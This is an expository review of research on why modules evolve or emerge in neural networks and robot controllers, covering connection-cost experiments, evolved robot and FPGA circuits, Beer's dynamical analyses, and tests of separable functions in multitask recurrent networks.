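Connections in a nervous system take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues asked whether selection for fewer and shorter connections would produce modules as a by-product. They used the retina task with the goal fixed at "both sides", and compared populations selected only for correct answers with populations also selected for low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Correct answers mattered more, because connection cost was used in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

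The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times, each time evolving a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. They then took networks with perfect scores and switched the goal. The table gives medians for Q, accuracy and number of generations.

| Measure | Selected for performance alone | Selected for performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
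| Networks with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Networks with one unit that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The third and fourth rows are better evidence for functional modules than Q is. Clune and colleagues found that networks with few, short connections tend to be modular even when they are random and can't do the task, so fewer and shorter connections may by themselves explain part of the rise in Q. But a random network is very unlikely to contain one unit that detects every left-hand object and another that detects every right-hand one.

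If a network has two such units, the fast adaptation is easy to explain. Suppose each unit sends 1 to the output unit when its side has an object and −1 when it doesn't. The output unit adds the two signals and a constant b, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is zero or more. With b = −1, the output is "yes" only when both sides have objects, while with b = 0, an object on either side is enough. In this simulation, b changes in steps of one, and about one offspring in 48 would have the required mutation, or about 20 networks in a population of 1,000 after one generation.

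Networks selected for performance alone seldom become modular because high performance doesn't require it. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect scores at many levels of modularity. But the high-scoring networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, so selection for low connection cost pushed populations towards modularity.

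Several features of the experiment favoured modules. The task was designed to split neatly into two halves, and the new goal used the same halves. The last layer before the output could have at most two units, just enough for one per half. The connection cost also still applied after the goal changed, so the faster adaptation may not be due entirely to the networks' modular structure.

The main result held up in some harder tests. Modularity still rose when the connection cost depended only on the number of connections and not their length, and when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs so that left and right pixels were mixed. Without the connection cost, modules did not evolve even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

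They also tried a task that can't be separated into halves, in which the network must detect whether any four of the eight pixels are on. Penalizing connections again raised Q, though not as high as on the separable task. Such a penalty can therefore produce structural modules even when the task has no obvious subtasks.

All these networks were feed-forward. The experiment shows how evolution might separate two parallel paths, but it can't show whether modules would evolve in a circuit that needs strong loops.

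### Modules within modules

Simon expected evolution to produce parts within parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) tested whether a connection cost would also produce this structure. They gave networks a three-step task on eight digits, each 0 or 1, arranged in four pairs. The first step is to check whether both digits in each pair are 1, which gives four answers. The second is to check whether the first two answers differ and whether the last two differ. The third is to check whether both pairs of answers differ. For the input 00 11 01 11, the first step gives 0, 1, 0, 1, the second gives 1, 1, and the final answer is 1.

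The score depended only on the final answer, so a network could solve the task in any way. Networks selected for performance alone tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Networks that were also penalized for their connections were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps, and adapted faster to related tasks.

Hierarchy and modularity usually rose together, so Mengistu and colleagues ran another experiment in which selection favoured networks with few connections but penalised modular ones. The modularity score, Q, was as low as in networks selected for performance alone, but the new networks were more hierarchical and adapted faster. This suggests that hierarchy helps even without strong modularity. However, these networks also had fewer connections for mutations to adjust, and Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain some or all of their advantage.

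### Wiring costs in trained networks

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, without any evolution. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, added a wiring cost to this kind of training. Their networks minimised

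L = E + η Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where E is the error on the task, D is the distance between two connected units, w is the weight of their connection, and η sets how much wiring costs. During training, the program also removed some connections and added others, with a preference for short ones. One of its rewiring methods has "evolutionary" in its name, but the experiment had no population of competing networks.

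Unlike the retina networks, the main networks in this study were recurrent. Each had 131 units placed at random around a circle. As η increased, Q and accuracy at recognising human activities both rose at first, then fell when the penalty on wiring became too large. The number of connections stayed fixed, so a drop in their number can't explain the rise in Q.

The modularity score, Q, may still depend a lot on the circular layout. Imagine 120 units on a ring, each connected to the ten nearest on either side. If we cut the ring into four equal arcs, only 220 of its 1,200 connections cross a cut, and Q is 980/1,200 − 1/4, or 0.57. This is a high score, but we could have made the cuts anywhere, and nothing distinguishes one arc from the next. A preference for short connections can therefore raise Q without producing parts that have different jobs.

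Zhang and colleagues tested whether modules had distinct jobs by removing them one at a time. With a wiring cost, the damage varied more across activities and depended more on which module was removed. But in the network they describe in detail, removing any one of three modules severely impaired recognition of several activities. The modules had become more specialised, but they did not each handle just one activity.

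They also placed units where the neurons lie in the worm *C. elegans* and in the larva of a sea squirt. With a moderate wiring cost, the trained networks still performed well, and their mix of short and long connections was similar to that in the animals. This supports the idea that brains balance wiring cost against performance, though networks with the same mix of connection lengths can connect different cells.

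### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved and trained networks that produce the same output. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The visitors had no set target, and many of the best pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them.

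A small network draws each picture by computing a colour from each pixel's position. Researchers can plot any unit's activity across all positions to show what that unit contributes. Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull, kept its general layout, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved and trained networks' pictures look identical.

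The networks differ greatly in their internal structure. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network may open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning.

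Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two matching sides, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which one mechanism handles each regularity and independent features stay separate. That separation is close to what this report means by functional modules.

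The trained network might have separable functions that are hidden in its joint activity, like those of the six-unit animal. Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they checked the directions in which activity varied most and when they changed many weights together in random directions. These checks make hidden order less likely, but the functions may separate along directions other than those of greatest variation.

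The evidence comes from detailed comparisons of just three pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is mostly that the models behave inconsistently, which could have other causes.

Besides being evolved, the Picbreeder networks started small, grew gradually, had no fixed target and depended on human taste, so the comparison does not show that evolution is better than gradient descent at producing modules. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull, so later changes could build on it. An earlier experiment used the same kind of evolution to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals. The lack of a target may therefore matter more than the use of evolution.

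### Tests of the skull result in 2026

Several studies have since tested which of these differences matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring but retrained most of its weights by gradient descent. Some of the symmetry returned, so part of the order seems to depend on which units are connected.

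They also started from ordinary trained networks and repeatedly removed units that behaved almost the same as others in their layer. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. The number of layers at which the method worked best differed between pictures. Their test counts the weights that can change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI model. Networks whose connections were removed in three standard ways scored zero. The test is crude, since it would also count a weight that does nothing.

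*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness (2026)* reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network usually left a picture that still looked like a skull, but the weights did not correspond neatly to features such as the mouth or eyes. Breeding without a target may therefore help, but may not be enough to produce the clean division seen in the original Picbreeder.

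In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks when training includes an additional goal. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had more regular and symmetrical units than one trained ordinarily. On a modular arithmetic task, the method also cut the training needed to learn the general rule by a factor of about twelve. Open-ended evolution may therefore not be necessary to produce orderly networks, though the evidence that the drawing network became better organised is mostly visual.

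*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests most directly whether this organisation matters. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the original comparison and the study by Sheppard and colleagues, trained skull networks to open and close the mouth using only the pixels in that part of the picture, then checked whether the rest of the face had changed. After 30 rounds, the evolved network still drew a skull close to the original, while the ordinary trained network's face had visibly deteriorated. The evolved network thus comes closer to meeting the definition of a functional module, since one feature can change without disturbing the others.

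The mouth positions came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which gave that network an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to create a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network again forgot less, although some other edited pictures worked less well. When they painted an X on one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal. Adding spare units to the evolved network also made it forget more, perhaps because training used them to build shortcuts that bypassed the existing organisation.

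### How far brains meet these conditions

Brains use material and energy to build and maintain their connections. Studies of several nervous systems suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring low, as the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed in the nineteenth century. But animals also keep many long connections, such as those between regions of the fly's brain, even though these take more resources. This fits the result from the trained networks, which performed worse when the penalty on wiring was too high.

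It is harder to say how separable an animal's tasks are. The two halves of the artificial retina need to exchange information only for the final answer. Some animal behaviours may be almost as independent. For example, related fly species have changed their response to a courtship signal while keeping other triggers for courtship. But walking, feeding and escape all compete for an animal's muscles, and deciding what to do may require information from every sense at once, which is more like counting pixels across the whole retina.

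Clune and colleagues also started with random networks, which lacked the entrenchment found in animals. Most mutations in their simulation changed a single connection or threshold, whereas a mutation in an animal can affect every neuron of a given type. But the skull's ancestry suggests that entrenchment can also help, because an early regularity can make later changes easier if they all build on it.

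Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes the retina experiment as a highly abstract model that represents no real animal, but thinks it demonstrates a mechanism by which modules can evolve. That seems fair. Judging by the simulations, functional modules are most plausible where extra wiring lowers fitness and each job requires little information from the others. Where jobs depend on constant feedback between circuits, the same pressure against wiring may produce dense local clusters that are still hard to study one at a time.

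## How evolved robot controllers and chips were analysed

The networks that evolved to read the artificial retina had no loops. In the 1990s, several researchers evolved robot controllers and electronic chips whose wiring could include loops, selecting only for performance, and then tried to work out how the best ones operated. They could record from every simulated unit, change any connection and examine the ancestors.

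### A robot that keeps away from walls

In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (1993), Husbands, Harvey and Cliff of the University of Sussex studied networks that steered a simulated robot with two driven wheels, two bumpers and four whiskers. The robot started near the wall of a round arena and scored points for time spent near the centre. It had only touch sensors, so it could detect the wall only by hitting it.

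Each unit adds up its excitatory inputs and a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, then halves the result. Its output stays between 0 and 1. A unit with strong enough input can also veto others, which cuts their output to 0.

Nearly all the successful networks contained what Husbands and colleagues call a generator unit, which excites itself through three or more loops and runs at full output without any input from outside. Its activity starts as noise. The noise averages zero, but the unit's output can't fall below zero, so downward pushes have no effect at the bottom while upward ones go round the loops and grow. Each loop halves the signal, so three loops together have a gain k of 1.5. To stay at full output even when the noise is at its lowest, the unit needs

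k(1 − 0.1) > 1

or a gain above 1.11. Two loops would give a gain of only 1. With three, Husbands and colleagues calculated, the unit will almost certainly reach full output within 40 network cycles, the shortest time the robot takes over a single step.

After about 20 generations, the best network had 14 units. Husbands and colleagues removed those with no outgoing connections, then plotted every sensor, unit and motor over time to find others that played no part in the behaviour. The remaining circuit was easy to follow. Unit 12, a generator, drives the right wheel at full speed and the left wheel at half speed, so the robot moves in a wide circle. When the back bumper or the front right whisker touches the wall, other units put the left wheel into reverse and veto unit 12, which stops the right wheel. The robot turns sharply away, the touch signal ends, and unit 12 starts again.

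By about generation 70, the robot scored higher by alternating between circles and straight lines. The circuits for turning away from the wall were still there, but unit 12 was no longer a generator. Unit 8 had taken over that role and now sent unit 12 an input of 1.0. Two other units added about 0.25 and 0.1, so unit 12's output was about half of 1.35, or 0.67. The right wheel happened to switch from half speed to full speed at 0.67, so noise kept switching it between the two. The label "generator" fitted unit 12 at generation 20 but was wrong 50 generations later, even though the network still did much the same thing.

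The analysis succeeded, and it needed both methods. The activity plots showed which units mattered, but the mathematics was needed to explain how a unit with no input could run at full output.

### Two robots with the same behaviour

In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) gave the robot two light sensors and evolved the direction of the sensors as well as the wiring. The arena had black walls and a white floor and ceiling. They evolved eight separate populations and analysed the best controller from each of the two most successful.

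Both robots drive to the centre and stay there. The first has its sensors 6 degrees to either side of straight ahead, and spins on the spot when it arrives. The second has its sensors 60 degrees to either side, but steers with only one of them. It drives backwards and circles tightly at the centre. As with the simulated crab circuits, very different settings produced nearly the same behaviour, so an explanation of one robot would not have applied to the other.

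In the first network, some units had no outgoing connections and were probably left over from earlier generations. Others had changed function, such as unit 2, which was originally the input for a touch sensor but now relayed visual signals and switched the robot between approaching the centre and spinning.

Cliff and colleagues could see the sequence much more clearly after they switched off the simulation's noise. In bright light, the robot makes a tight turn until it faces the dark wall and unit 2 falls silent. That briefly frees another unit to excite unit 13, which then keeps itself active through a loop. When the light brightens again, the robot makes a wide turn towards the centre instead of a tight one. Bright light can therefore lead to either turn, and a feed-forward account that ignored unit 13's loop could not predict which.

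Switching off noise is useful but risky. Although it hardly changed this robot's performance, a silent generator unit would stay silent without noise unless something else excited it.

Cliff and colleagues report that almost none of the networks they analysed had a clearly identifiable structure. They also note that both controllers depend on the arena's proportions, which determine how bright the centre looks. Understanding only the network would therefore not be enough to predict what the robot does in a wider arena.

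### A chip that distinguishes two tones

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved circuits on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits, to evolve a circuit whose output would be high for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and low for the other.

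The task is hard because each cell responds within 5 billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every thousandth of a second and the other every ten-thousandth. Engineers would normally supply a clock to measure time and to control feedback by letting it act only at set moments, but Thompson supplied none. His program tested each of 50 circuits on ten half-second bursts of sound and bred from the best. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly.

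The wiring diagram was full of loops. Thompson first deleted everything with no path to the output, about half of the diagram. A program then picked cells at random, clamped (fixed) each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept the clamp only if the score didn't drop. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable harm, so Thompson had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Removing parts one by one can therefore miss small contributions as well as redundant ones.

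The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson clamped them. One of them mattered a great deal even though nothing used its result. The wiring diagram had to be missing some interactions between cells, and Thompson suggested that these occurred through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit is famous partly for its sensitivity to its surroundings, which some accounts exaggerate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes it as working only at the specific temperatures in the lab. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the range of 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. Just outside that range, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. When he moved the whole population to another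 part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but one of its relatives was within 0.1 per cent of perfect.

### Taking the chip's circuit apart

Three years later, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell tried to find out how the circuit measured time. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this was not quite true. This let them draw the circuit as three parts, A, B and C, with the output coming from a loop in part C.

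The drawing showed that a high input breaks every feedback loop in parts A and B. The gates there include ANDs and ORs, and a single input can fix the output of such a gate regardless of the others. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the output of every gate in A and B is constant, and it stays so until the input goes low again.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changes only just after the input falls, and that it depends on how long the input was high. This was astonishing. A high pulse lasts 50 millionths of a second for one tone and 500 for the other, and the circuit seemed to be completely still throughout. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end, the output was correct. They looked for a hidden timer:

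| Possible timer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity somewhere in the circuit | Measure the power it uses | Falls to its resting level during the pulse |
| Activity in a particular loop | Connect signals from each loop to an outside pin | None during the pulse |
| Very brief pulses going round a loop | Build a detector from two cells | Detects none |
| The arrangement of gates and their delays | Simulate the circuit, and rebuild it from separate chips | Neither version can do the task |

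Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use. The timing therefore came from some physical detail that the diagram left out.

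Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in one of two ways, and parts B and C use the difference during the first 100 billionths of a second to set a steady high or low output. They reproduced this second stage in simulation. They also explained the grey cells, which all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from A to B and C. The delays on these paths are critical, and changing them in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

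They never found out how the pulse's length affects part A's starting state. They ruled out heating and several other causes, and guessed that a tiny unintended capacitor in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even so, they could judge whether the circuit was likely to keep working over long periods, which evolution had not tested. A circuit with many loops might work for weeks and then suddenly malfunction. This one is unlikely to, because every high pulse returns all its gates to the same fixed state, so a fault has little chance to build up from one cycle to the next.

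The circuit can be explained only partly by its parts. It contains many loops, but the input breaks most of them at least a thousand times a second, so a researcher can trace each decision from the end of one pulse without knowing what the loops did before it. The functions of parts B and C can be understood separately. Part A behaves differently when rebuilt from equivalent components, so the circuit is not what Levins calls a composed system, as an engineer's circuit would be.

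The experiment can also be repeated. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, built an open-source platform for evolving circuits on FPGAs without a clock. They used it to evolve two new kinds of circuit, including one that produces pulses, and tested how well evolved circuits work when the temperature or their position on the chip changes.

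### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer went further than the Sussex group in explaining a single controller. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right as objects fall towards it. It should catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors measure the distance to the object in different directions and feed five interneurons, which all connect to each other and drive two motor neurons. Each neuron's state s changes according to

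τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted input)

where τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

The agent moves under the object, scans back and forth across it, and then either settles beneath it or moves away. Beer tested the agent with objects of many shapes to find out what it responds to, and width mattered most. The circle was 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33. Beer also swapped the circle and diamond for each other during the fall. The agent's commitment to catching or avoiding appeared and disappeared several times, and became firm only when the action was nearly complete.

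Beer explained this behaviour at three levels. At the first, he followed the agent, its neurons and the object as one system with 16 variables. The system's paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right, and the bundles cross each time the agent scans. The agent catches an object when the bundles run into each other at the midline. Wider objects make them separate earlier. This explained why the agent mistakenly caught some shapes slightly narrower than a diamond, and implied two further ranges of mistaken catches among objects wider than any the agent had evolved with. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both ranges.

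For the second level, he separated the agent from its surroundings. He imagined holding an object still at each position and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. The resulting map has regions that push the agent towards the object, others that push it away, and a central region where it stops. Because the neurons respond slowly, the agent overshoots and swings back, which produces the scanning. With a circle, it eventually runs out of momentum in the central region. A diamond crosses more of the sensors' lines of sight, so the regions that push the agent away are larger and drive it off before it can settle.

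The third level is the most direct test of a feed-forward explanation. Beer calculated each interneuron's response first with only the connections from the sensors, then with the connections between interneurons as well. The feed-forward version already contained the central stopping region. The recurrent connections strengthened some responses, weakened others, and created places where the network could settle into different states depending on what had happened before.

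Connections between interneurons also turned out to be essential for catching circles. During the last scan, interneuron 12 inhibits interneuron 9, which stops the agent's sideways movement. Beer predicted that cutting this connection at that moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did. The feed-forward part of the network therefore explains where the agent could stop, but not whether it will stop there.

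Beer found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons that seemed to represent the object's width. The same interneurons are active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. If an object stays still very close to the agent, the agent centres itself under a diamond and avoids a circle, so its usual responses depend on the object falling. Beer concludes that catching circles is a property of the brain, body and surroundings together. But he says that explaining how the behaviour arises requires taking that system apart, and his own predictions came from doing so.

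### Walking circuits that work in turns

Beer had earlier found a different kind of part in circuits that produce the walking rhythm. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved large populations of these circuits with three, four or five neurons and studied the ten best of each size.

All of these circuits could be divided into "dynamical modules", sets of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another while the signals they receive from the other neurons stay almost constant. Each module's switch makes the next module unstable, so that it switches too, and the cycle continues until the leg has completed a step. The whole circuit is recurrent, but at any moment a researcher needs to follow only the neurons that are switching. Researchers can also use this description to predict the effects of changing a circuit's connections.

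This resembles Simon's near-decomposability, except that the modules are separated in time instead of in the wiring. In many circuits, the grouping of neurons changed during a single cycle, so the modules are not fixed parts that someone could cut out. Connections and settings also varied widely between individuals that walked about equally well. The general principle held in all 30 circuits, but the details had to be worked out separately for each one. Only some of the single-neuron modules had a clear function.

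### Modules that match no named task

Like the six-unit animal, a robot controller without loops can be hard to describe in familiar terms. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot with a gripper, which had to pick up cylinders in a walled arena and drop them outside. He compared five designs. In one, he divided the job himself, with one module in control when the gripper was empty and another when it was full. In another, each of the four motor outputs had two competing modules, and evolution determined when each took control.

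Nolfi ran evolution ten times with each design and tested the best controllers on a real robot. Seven of the ten controllers with an evolved division of labour cleared the arena without a mistake, compared with one or two of the ten for each of the other designs, including the one whose division Nolfi chose himself.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the winning design had more than twice as many adjustable bits as the hand-made one. More interestingly, one of the most successful robots used both modules only for the right wheel. Both were active in every phase an observer would name: looking for a cylinder, approaching it, avoiding walls and carrying the cylinder away. One module turned the wheel forwards. The other turned it backwards, and took over when an object was within about 30 millimetres and roughly in front of the robot.

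Nolfi gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, approaching a cylinder and avoiding a wall require the same movements from most positions, so separate modules would have to learn much of the same thing twice. Second, to choose between such modules, the robot would always need to know whether it was facing a wall or a cylinder, and its sensors can distinguish them only from certain positions. The evolved modules separate situations that produce similar sensor readings but need very different movements. A researcher can describe this sensible division exactly, but no one would have proposed it just from watching the robot.

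### Ancestors as evidence

Thompson and Layzell found the ancestor useful because it showed the timing effect, which the clean output of later generations hid. They recommend studying an ability soon after it first appears, when evolution has had less time to refine it. Comparing an ancestor that has the ability with its parent that lacks it is also a natural experiment, because the two differ by only a few mutations. Even the closely related fly species that biologists compare differ by many more.

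Studying a system's ancestors can also mislead. Judging by generation 20, an analyst would have identified unit 12 as the source of the Sussex robot's steady movement, but the final network relied on unit 8. The unused units in the first light-seeking robot probably had functions once, so an explanation based on its ancestors might include parts that no longer matter. Thompson and Layzell avoided this problem by checking that the final circuit still contained the ancestor's oscillations.

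### What the small systems allowed

Every successful analysis in these experiments began by simplifying the system. The researchers removed idle units, switched off noise, held an object still or treated transistors as perfect logic gates, then checked what the simplification had left out. Beer's explanation is the most convincing because it predicted mistakes on new objects and the effect of a precisely timed cut. The Sussex explanations, from Husbands and colleagues and from Cliff and colleagues, fit their robots' behaviour closely but relied more on matching records of activity than on predicting the results of new interventions.

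These methods were practical partly because the systems were tiny. Beer's agent had only 14 neurons, but he still couldn't picture all 16 dimensions of its behaviour at once, so he tried various three-dimensional views until one made the pattern clear. He didn't need a complete picture because the agent visits only a small fraction of its possible states. A larger network might also stay within a small region, but there would be far more views to search. Beer also noted that nobody had yet compared many agents on the same task, as he and his colleagues had done for walking.

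Beer, Chiel and Gallagher conclude from their walking circuits that, without other constraints, there is "no compelling reason" to expect larger circuits to divide into functional parts. That fits the simulations in which modules evolved only when selection penalised connections. Thompson, Beer and the Sussex group selected for behaviour alone, so their systems may be harder to divide than brains, which also have to limit their wiring.

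The chip's circuit was the one system whose central mechanism remained unexplained, even though it had just 32 working cells. The simulated controllers' equations contain everything that can affect their behaviour, however hard they are to interpret. But the chip's behaviour depended partly on a property that nobody had thought to include in the circuit diagram, much as a brain's behaviour may depend on hormones that are missing from its connectome.

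## Whether the functions of trained networks can be separated

The evolved controllers and circuits had at most a few dozen working units, so researchers could examine every unit. Trained networks may have billions, and many of their units take part in several functions. Researchers have therefore devised tests of whether a network's functions can be separated even when its units can't be sorted by function. The tests often disagree, mostly because they define "part" differently.

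### More features than units

A network can carry signals for more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units carry three signals, for light, odour and touch. On a graph with one unit's activity on each axis, the signals can point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. A later unit reads one signal by taking a weighted sum of the two units' activity, which measures how far that activity extends in the signal's direction, and sets negative totals to zero.

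If only light is present, at strength 1, the light reading is 1. The totals for odour and touch are both −0.5, so their readings are correctly 0. If light and odour occur together, their readings are each only 0.5. If all three occur together, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Two units provide only two independent directions, which limits how cleanly the light, odour and touch readings can be separated. Removing the light direction from the two units' activity eliminates the light reading but also reduces the odour reading from 1 to 0.75. Slanting the axes could protect the odour reading, but only by making the touch reading worse.

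Units can also respond to several signals without superposition. M1 and M2 do this in the six-unit animal, where a rotation separates the signals. Saha and colleagues point out that functions spread over many units may or may not be separable, so researchers need to test each case.

### Networks that learn many tasks

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 related tasks involving decisions, comparisons and short-term memory. After training, the units had formed clusters without anyone designing them. Each cluster was active in only some of the tasks, and silencing one mainly impaired a related set of tasks.

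Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, worked out what such clusters do. In one of their tasks, a network sees a direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction, while in another it responds in the opposite direction. During the wait, a network trained on both tasks stored a direction using a single ring of nearly stable states, with one state for each direction. The task instruction affected where on the ring the network's activity ended up, and from then on both tasks used the same memory.

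Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif. They thought networks might reuse motifs across tasks because the networks had too few units, but networks almost ten times as large reused them too. When the units' activity could not be negative, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif. The clusters have clear functions, such as remembering a direction, but these functions don't match the tasks one to one.

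The clusters are clear in networks with "softplus" units, whose activity is always positive, but not in networks with "tanh" units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1. One likely reason is that units limited to positive values can't easily carry rotated signals. In the six-unit animal, M2 is light minus odour, which is negative whenever the odour is stronger, so a unit that couldn't go below zero would lose part of the signal. Yang and colleagues concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

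### Sorting, rotating and slanting

Saha and colleagues revisited this conclusion using their three levels of modularity. At the first level, they sort the units into groups, and at the second, they rotate the axes. A variant of the six-unit animal shows why a third level might be necessary. Suppose M1 carries light alone and M2 carries light plus odour, while steering depends on M1 and speed depends on M2 minus M1. If light is 3 and odour is 1, then M1 is 3 and M2 is 4, so speed depends on the difference of 1, which is the odour value.

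Silencing M1 abolishes steering but also raises speed from 1 to 4. Rotating the axes doesn't separate the effects of light and odour either. Light moves the activity along the diagonal and odour moves it straight up, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart, while rotated axes stay perpendicular. But an experimenter can remove only the effect of odour by setting M2 equal to M1, or only the effect of light by subtracting 3 from both units. This is equivalent to using slanted axes, which Saha and colleagues' general linear maps allow.

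They trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks and concentrated on two that have nothing in common. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. For each unit they calculated

F = (V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are how much the unit's activity varies across trials of each task. F is 1 for a unit that varies only in the first task and −1 for one that varies only in the second. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of the units had a score above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent did.

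The researchers then removed each candidate part while the network was running and measured the damage with a double-dissociation index:

D = min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)

Here s₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 when they remove the part for task 1, c₁ is the drop on task 1 when they remove the part for task 2, and s₂ and c₂ are the equivalents for task 2. They count a negative result as 0. The index is therefore high only if removing each part greatly reduces accuracy on its own task but has little effect on the other.

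| Way of dividing the network | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting units by F | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotating the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

(A general linear map can do everything a rotation can, so its slightly lower score in the softplus network must come from an imperfect search.)

A more thorough search for groups of units in the tanh network reached only 0.08. The two tasks do separate in this network, but along directions that cut across the units.

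An index of 0.47 is also better than it may seem, because a damaged network can be right by luck. Results from a second experiment show how much luck matters. The network in that experiment sees moving coloured dots and has to report either their motion or their colour. Each has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

| Part removed | Correct on motion | Correct on colour |
|---|---|---|
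| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller of the two intended drops is 31.4 percentage points and the larger of the two unintended ones is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. If the network can do no worse than guessing, the index can be at most about 0.37. The functions separated only with a general linear map. Sorting units and rotating axes both gave indices near zero.

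The last row shows that the separation is incomplete. Removing everything outside the two subspaces lowers performance on each task by about 15 points, so describing the network as a motion part and a colour part would leave out something that both tasks depend on.

### Whether the search creates the separation it finds

A flexible enough search might find a separation in any network, given 256 dimensions to choose from. The training rewarded each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task, which isn't quite the same as rewarding separation. But every 100 rounds the program estimated how selective the damage would be, and at the end it kept the version with the best estimate.

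Saha and colleagues checked their results by measuring the final effects on new trials and comparing the trained maps with controls. In the motion and colour networks, the real maps scored 0.26, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. These results make it unlikely that the search itself produced the separation.

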